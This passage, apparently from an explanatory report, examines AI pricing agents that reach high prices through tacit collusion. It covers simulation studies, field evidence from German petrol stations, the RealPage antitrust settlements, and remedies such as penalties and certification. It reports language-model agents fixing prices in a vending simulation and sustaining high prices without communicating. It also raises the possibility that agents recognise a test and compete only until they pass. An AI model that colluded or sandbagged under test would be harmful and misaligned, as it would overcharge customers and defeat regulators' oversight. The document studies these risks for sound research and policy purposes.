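A simulation's results can go out of date when a new model replaces the old one. With the same profit prompt, GPT-5.2's profits were much closer to the competitive level than GPT-4's, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference for one row of a web page. Keppo and colleagues used an open model, so others can still repeat their experiment, but the result may not apply to the model a firm buys next year.

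Researchers can check whether a result still holds for new models by keeping the simulated market and running each new model in it. They can also look for results that hold across several models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* repeats its main comparison with models from three families to see whether the order of the results stays the same. A firm could similarly refuse automatic updates and test each new version before letting it set real prices.

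The simplicity of the simulated market is harder to correct. A real kettle seller has hundreds of products, customers who remember being overcharged, and competitors that may enter at any time. Simplification can also produce behaviour that researchers wrongly attribute to the agent, which is the central concern of *When Guardrails Look Effective*. In the freight market, for example, prices rose partly because the pricing rule raised them faster than it lowered them.

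Before testing a complicated case, a researcher should confirm that the agents can handle an easy one with a known answer. Keppo and colleagues first checked that their agents could find the monopoly and competitive prices in a single-round market, and the results came within 5% of both. Without this check, a high price might only have shown that the agents had misunderstood their instructions.

The next step is to add realistic features to the simulation one at a time. If high prices disappear once new sellers can enter, the original result applies only to markets that are hard to enter. No simulation can include every feature of a real market, so researchers also need data from real firms.

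### What happened at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have had to report every price change to the authorities since 2013, and the reports are public. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how the software affected margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. Their 2021 draft describes records for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

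The records do not show which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. According to a summary by two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they looked at four things:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
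- how it reacted to local weather

The paper counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017. The earlier draft used three measures and counted about 30%, so the classification depends partly on the method.

A station that buys pricing software may also have a new manager or face weaker competition, either of which could raise its margin. To separate these effects from the software's, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that its head office supported it. Head office's decision should have little to do with conditions at any single station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if brands introduced other pricing changes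 at the same time.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. For a station that normally earned 8 US cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about $1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank. If the software had simply predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, so this pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

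Two further findings fit tacit collusion. In markets where every station had adopted pricing programs, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs, as one would expect if the programs had to learn not to undercut each other.

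Another possible explanation is that fast, automated pricing raises prices without the usual collusive strategies, which Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows can happen in theory. If a seller's software will match any price cut at once, its competitor gains little by cutting. This fits the markets where every station adopted such software. But in Brown and MacKay's theory, prices can also rise when only one firm has the better technology, and Assad and colleagues found no such increase.

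### Mark-ups across the wider economy

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect across American industries. They could not observe pricing software directly either, so they searched for online job advertisements that mentioned pricing and required AI skills. These rose from 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 1.61% in 2021, then fell to 1.34% in early 2024.

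The researchers matched the advertisements to public companies' accounts. For each extra percentage point by which the AI share of a company's pricing jobs rose between 2010 and 2023, its mark-up (sales divided by the cost of goods sold) typically grew by about 0.26% more. If a kettle costs a company $10 and sells for $14, an extra ten-point rise would correspond to a price of about $14.36. The link was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the companies' starting characteristics, such as size and productivity. It came from medium-sized companies, and there was no clear effect among the smallest or largest third.

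These figures do not show that AI pricing caused the higher mark-ups. A January 2026 summary by the Kansas City Fed describes companies' finances as changing after they begin to use AI pricing, but the main comparison covers only the start and end of a 13-year period. Companies whose mark-ups were already growing may have had more money to hire AI specialists. In Adams and colleagues' own model, a company with no competitors uses AI to learn what customers will pay and charges more as a result, so their explanation does not involve collusion.

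The data also miss companies that buy pricing software from a vendor instead of hiring specialists. This is a serious gap for studying shared AI decisions, because buying from the same vendor is one of the most likely ways for competitors to end up with the same software.

### What the field data can confirm

The petrol study gives real-world support to one important result from the simulations, that competing pricing programs can keep margins high. Its data end in 2018, so it cannot confirm the results for language models. Adams and colleagues use job advertisements up to early 2024, but their list of AI skills does not include language models. Keppo and colleagues note that language-model pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Neither field study tests whether AI agents cause unstable orders or crowd around one supplier.

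The petrol data also cannot show whether sharing a model matters, because nobody outside the firms knows which software each station used. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities carry out a census of pricing software.

Even the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. In Keppo and colleagues' simulation, two patient agents raised the price by 22%, from 1.47 to 1.80, whereas the 40% increase at petrol stations was in the margin. The cost in the simulation stayed at 1, so the margin there rose by about 70%.

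Researchers could still use the petrol study to test a simulation. They could simulate a market with two stations and public prices, using the kinds of software available in 2017, and see whether margins rise only when both stations automate. If the simulation reproduced this pattern, its results would deserve more trust when they replaced the old software with language models, although the new agents might still behave differently from those in real markets.

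### From possible failures to likely ones

A single run can show that a failure is possible if the records rule out a software error and the agents' instructions are ones a firm might really use. The vending simulation showed this for price-fixing, to the extent that firms would tell an agent to "do whatever it takes". Showing that a failure will not happen is much harder, because a failure that occurs in 10% of runs still has about a 4% chance of never appearing in 30 runs.

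Simulations are also useful for comparing remedies, because an unrealistic feature of the market often affects both sides of the comparison. In the Beer Game, a budget limit cut average costs for all four models, while rewording the goal helped two and hurt two, so a firm has better reason to try the limit first. The comparison can still mislead if a remedy's effect depends on an unrealistic feature. In the freight market, for example, the effect of showing free capacity may have depended on shippers choosing in turn.

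Researchers can rank causes by changing one thing at a time. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding a rival's prices mattered more than having agents choose probabilities instead of a single price. Such a ranking is more likely to carry over to real markets than the exact effect sizes, especially if it holds for several models.

Forecasting how often a failure will occur requires information that no simulation contains. Suppose sellers keep prices high in 80% of runs when their agents have similar set-ups and in 10% when the set-ups differ. If agents have similar set-ups in a fifth of real markets, about 24% of markets would have high prices. If they have similar set-ups in four-fifths, about 66% would. To choose between these forecasts, researchers would have to find out which agents firms use and how firms set them up. To estimate the cost to customers, they would also need to know how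 large those markets are, how far prices rise and how long they stay high.

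## What do competition law and market rules do about shared AI decisions?

Competition law forbids some of the ways rival firms can arrive at a high price and permits others, even though customers pay the same in each case. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid agreements that restrict competition. The two kettle wholesalers would therefore break the law if they agreed to charge $16. They generally would not if each charged $16 only because it had noticed that the other did, which lawyers call parallel pricing.

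*Position* (2026), a conference paper on AI pricing agents, traces this tolerance to the assumption that human rivals who never talk will find it hard to settle on a high price and keep it there, while those who do talk tend to leave emails or messages that a court can read. The textbook exception is a petrol station that silently copies the price across the road. The AI agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without communicating, which weakens the assumption.

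The same $16 could therefore have a different legal status depending on how the wholesalers came to charge it.

| How both wholesalers come to charge $16 | Is there an agreement? | Usual legal position |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on $16 and tell their agents to charge it | Yes | Illegal |
| They give private sales data to one vendor, whose software recommends prices to both | Disputed | Risky, and the subject of recent lawsuits |
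| Each separately chooses the same language model | No | Generally lawful |
| Their agents settle on $16 by watching each other's prices | No | Generally lawful |

Using an AI agent does not make an agreement legal. *Position* argues that if two firms' chatbots emailed each other about raising prices, prosecutors could readily use the emails as evidence. The sellers' agents in the vending simulation left this kind of record. But nobody had asked them to fix prices, so a court would have to decide whether an agreement that no manager ordered or knew about counts as the firm's own.

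Two wholesalers that separately buy the most popular model have made no agreement, even if the model's biases lead both to charge $16. Their legal position would be weaker if they had agreed to buy the same model, or if they knowingly let a vendor retrain it on both firms' private results, as in Cao and Hu's theory, which would pool their confidential data.

### RealPage and shared rent-setting software

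The best-known American case about pooled data concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. The complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, alleges that competing landlords agreed to share nonpublic information about their rents and leases, which RealPage used to train and run the software that advised them all. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the software had features designed to limit rent decreases and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival landlords shared sensitive information.

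RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data once the data are at least 12 months old, but the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. A monitor checks that the company complies.

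The department also sued several large landlords, one of which, Willow Bridge, has agreed to terms that deal more directly with shared decisions. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, Willow Bridge may not agree "expressly or tacitly" with another landlord to use a particular pricing product. It may not use another company's product that pays it or requires it to accept the recommended rents. Unless the product comes from RealPage, Willow Bridge must also give the department a certificate from the vendor that the product follows the rules.

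The rules for Willow Bridge generally bar it from using software whose model was trained on other owners' nonpublic data, however old. But they make a large exception for any product that meets the terms of the RealPage settlement, which allow training on old data.

Both settlements also leave landlords free to use public data, such as the asking rents on a rival's website. Two landlords could separately buy the same software, feed it the same public rents and receive similar recommendations. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the RealPage deal a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The law firm Taft also expected little change, telling landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could mostly continue with "business as usual". According to Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing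 Concerns*, the government told the court that the settlement fully resolves the problem with RealPage's software. The settlement does deal with private data, which was central to the complaint. But the language models in the pricing experiments needed only their rivals' public prices, so similar terms would not have stopped them.

After the federal settlement, RealPage argued that the deal left the states with nothing to sue over, and a group of states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have each agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Courthouse News; MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and landlords that had used RealPage's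 software (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026). Settlements end disputes without a ruling on the facts, so these don't establish how much shared software a court would accept.

California has made such lawsuits easier to bring. *Position* describes the state's Assembly Bill 325, from 2025, as protecting plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. This helps if rivals have hidden an agreement, but probably much less if their agents reached a high price without one. The Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of using pricing algorithms to induce competitors to raise their prices. Because that case concerns the conduct of one powerful firm, it does not require proof that rivals agreed on anything.

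### Who answers for a bad purchase?

A firm usually has to pay for what its AI agent orders, because the agent cannot own money or be sued. If a shop's agent orders 1,000 kettles instead of 100, the shop owes the wholesaler for 1,000 unless the wholesaler agrees to cancel. Courts in many countries may release a buyer if the seller must have known that the order was a mistake, but 1,000 kettles might look like a normal order to a large wholesaler. Whether the shop can recover its loss from the agent's developer depends largely on the contract between them, so a spending cap enforced by software is a more dependable protection than a lawsuit.

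### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest remedy for high prices is to write a ban on collusion into an agent's instructions. *Position* reports a test of this in the standard market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The researchers used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and ran each set of instructions 20 times.

| Instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
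|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

Under the ban, the agents priced so badly that they drove customers away, which left both sides worse off. Someone who looked only at profit would wrongly conclude that the ban had worked. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so the failure may come partly from the small model's limited ability.

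Changing the model itself was more effective. The researchers compared the model's internal activity at moments that led to higher and lower future profits, then used the difference to push the model away from collusion while it was reasoning. The average price fell to 1.49. The method also worked with three sellers and with larger models from another family. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which most providers of commercial models do not give their customers. A firm with that access could also push the model toward collusion. When the researchers did this, it produced the strongest collusion in any of the tests, with a profit gain of 0.78.

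### Rules that change what collusion pays

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban on collusion with rules that carry penalties. In its simulated market, two firms repeatedly decide how much to make of each of two products. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition for it. The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules, using GPT-5 mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs.

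To enforce the rules, ordinary code checked public sales figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm that kept showing such signs received a warning, then fines, and in the worst cases a suspension from the market. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A firm could reduce its fine by correcting its behaviour for two rounds. Every round, each agent received a notice of its standing.

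| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall. It reduced collusion between Grok-4 Fast agents but increased it between GPT-5 mini agents. Penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, by about as much in mixed pairs as in pairs of the same model.

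Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition. Penalties deter collusion if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is what the penalty costs the firm. Each kettle wholesaler earns an extra $4,000 a week at $16. If the chance of a penalty is 25% a week, the penalty must cost at least $16,000. A fine of 35% of the wholesaler's $36,000 profit would be only $12,600, which is too little, but a fine of 75% would be $27,000.

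The experiment probably overstates how well such rules would protect customers. The code issued penalties based on whether one firm dominated a product and whether firms specialised, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid the pattern that brought fines without competing much harder. The fines may also account for part of the 16% fall in profit, so that fall is not clear evidence of stronger competition. The system took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, including 427 fines, which would be a lot of enforcement for a real regulator.

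A test that measured prices directly also supports the use of penalties. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in the standard market, using Fish and colleagues' profit and undercutting prompts. The table shows the results for the profit prompt, with seven runs of each version.

| Rule | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
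| None | 1.730 | 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.582 | 6 |
| Penalty that grows with overcharging | 1.508 | 3 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 0 |

Garra based the penalty on the economist Joseph Harrington's theory of how cartels respond to damages. A seller's potential penalty grew with how long it overcharged and by how much. The agents did not know about the rule and saw only that their profits were lower. In the last 50 rounds, the penalty averaged less than 5% of profit.

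The third seller brought prices below even the competitive level for that market, about 1.38. Bichler and colleagues found that adding sellers did not reliably lower prices, but their sellers were language models that could also keep prices high. Garra's third seller set its prices at random around 1.47 and never responded to the other two, so they could not draw it into keeping prices high. A regulator that makes it easier for new firms to enter a market cannot make them set prices as this seller did.

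Penalties barely lowered the price in *Position*, from 1.67 to 1.64. A copy of the pricing model decided the fines in that experiment, while the other two experiments used fixed formulas. The fines may have had little effect because agents learn more easily from predictable penalties, and a copy of the agents' own model may also have been too lenient. But fixed formulas can be hard to apply in real markets. Garra's formula requires the competitive price, which regulators can only estimate outside a simulation.

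Online marketplaces can change sellers' incentives without imposing fines. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), studied rules that give sellers a more prominent place if they cut prices. The kettle example shows why the length of this reward matters. Suppose a week in the top place doubles a wholesaler's gain from undercutting, from $4,500 to $9,000. If its rival would respond by charging $14 permanently, the wholesaler would still do better to keep its price at $16 if its discount factor is at least 0.69, up from 0.53. Nearly every firm discounts next week's profit less heavily than that. To make undercutting worthwhile, the marketplace would have to keep favouring the price-cutter after the rival responded. A short reward might be enough for agents that charge $16 only because they have not discovered that a lower price is more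 profitable.

### Should AI agents need a certificate?

*Position* proposes requiring AI agents that reason step by step to pass a test before they make decisions that affect markets. A regulator would assume that such agents collude, and a firm that wanted to use one would have to show otherwise. The regulator would not need to prove an agreement, because the test would examine the agent's prices and profits. According to both *Position* and *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), reading an agent's written reasoning has not been enough on its own to detect collusion.

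The proposal sets some conditions for the test but leaves the details open. Testers would keep the simulated markets off the public internet and replace them often, so that developers could not train agents to pass. Each agent would face copies of itself as well as rivals known to collude or compete. It would have to charge close to the competitive price. Low profit alone would not be enough, since an agent can also earn little by charging far too much. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions, and a firm would lose the certificate if it added to them or retrained the model.

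The evidence behind the proposal supports testing agents more than it supports assuming that they all collude. The main experiments used one small model, and some other agents, such as Keystone's o3-mini agents, cut their prices to compete.

Critics could also object that the rule would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. *Position* replies that the law tolerates this in people only because they find it hard to sustain. Competing German petrol stations that all adopted pricing software had higher margins, which gives the reply some support.

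The cost would depend on how often firms had to repeat the test. A run with two sellers and 300 rounds requires 600 decisions, which would cost about $3.30 at the prices assumed for the parts market. Running an agent 100 times against each of ten kinds of rival would cost about $3,300. A firm that rewrote its agent's instructions every week, and had to retest each time, would pay around $170,000 a year. A large retailer could afford that, but a kettle shop could not. A certificate that covered a model for many uses would spread the cost over many firms, but it would be weaker evidence of how any one firm's agent would set prices, because prices depend so much on an agent's instructions.

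An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and compete only until it passes. *Position* compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars reduced their emissions only during tests. The paper suggests looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, which would require the developer's cooperation.

A badly designed test could make markets less efficient. In the parts market, the competitive price rises from about $10 to about $18 during the shortage. A test that rewarded only low prices would fail an agent that correctly raised its price, and might pass one that kept charging $10 and let the scarce parts go to whichever factory inflated its order most. Testers would therefore need to calculate the competitive price for each situation, including unusual ones.

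Certification could also make firms' decisions less independent. If only a few agents passed, or if small firms could afford only a ready-made one, more rivals would use the same software. They might all price competitively, as certified, and still misjudge demand at the same time.
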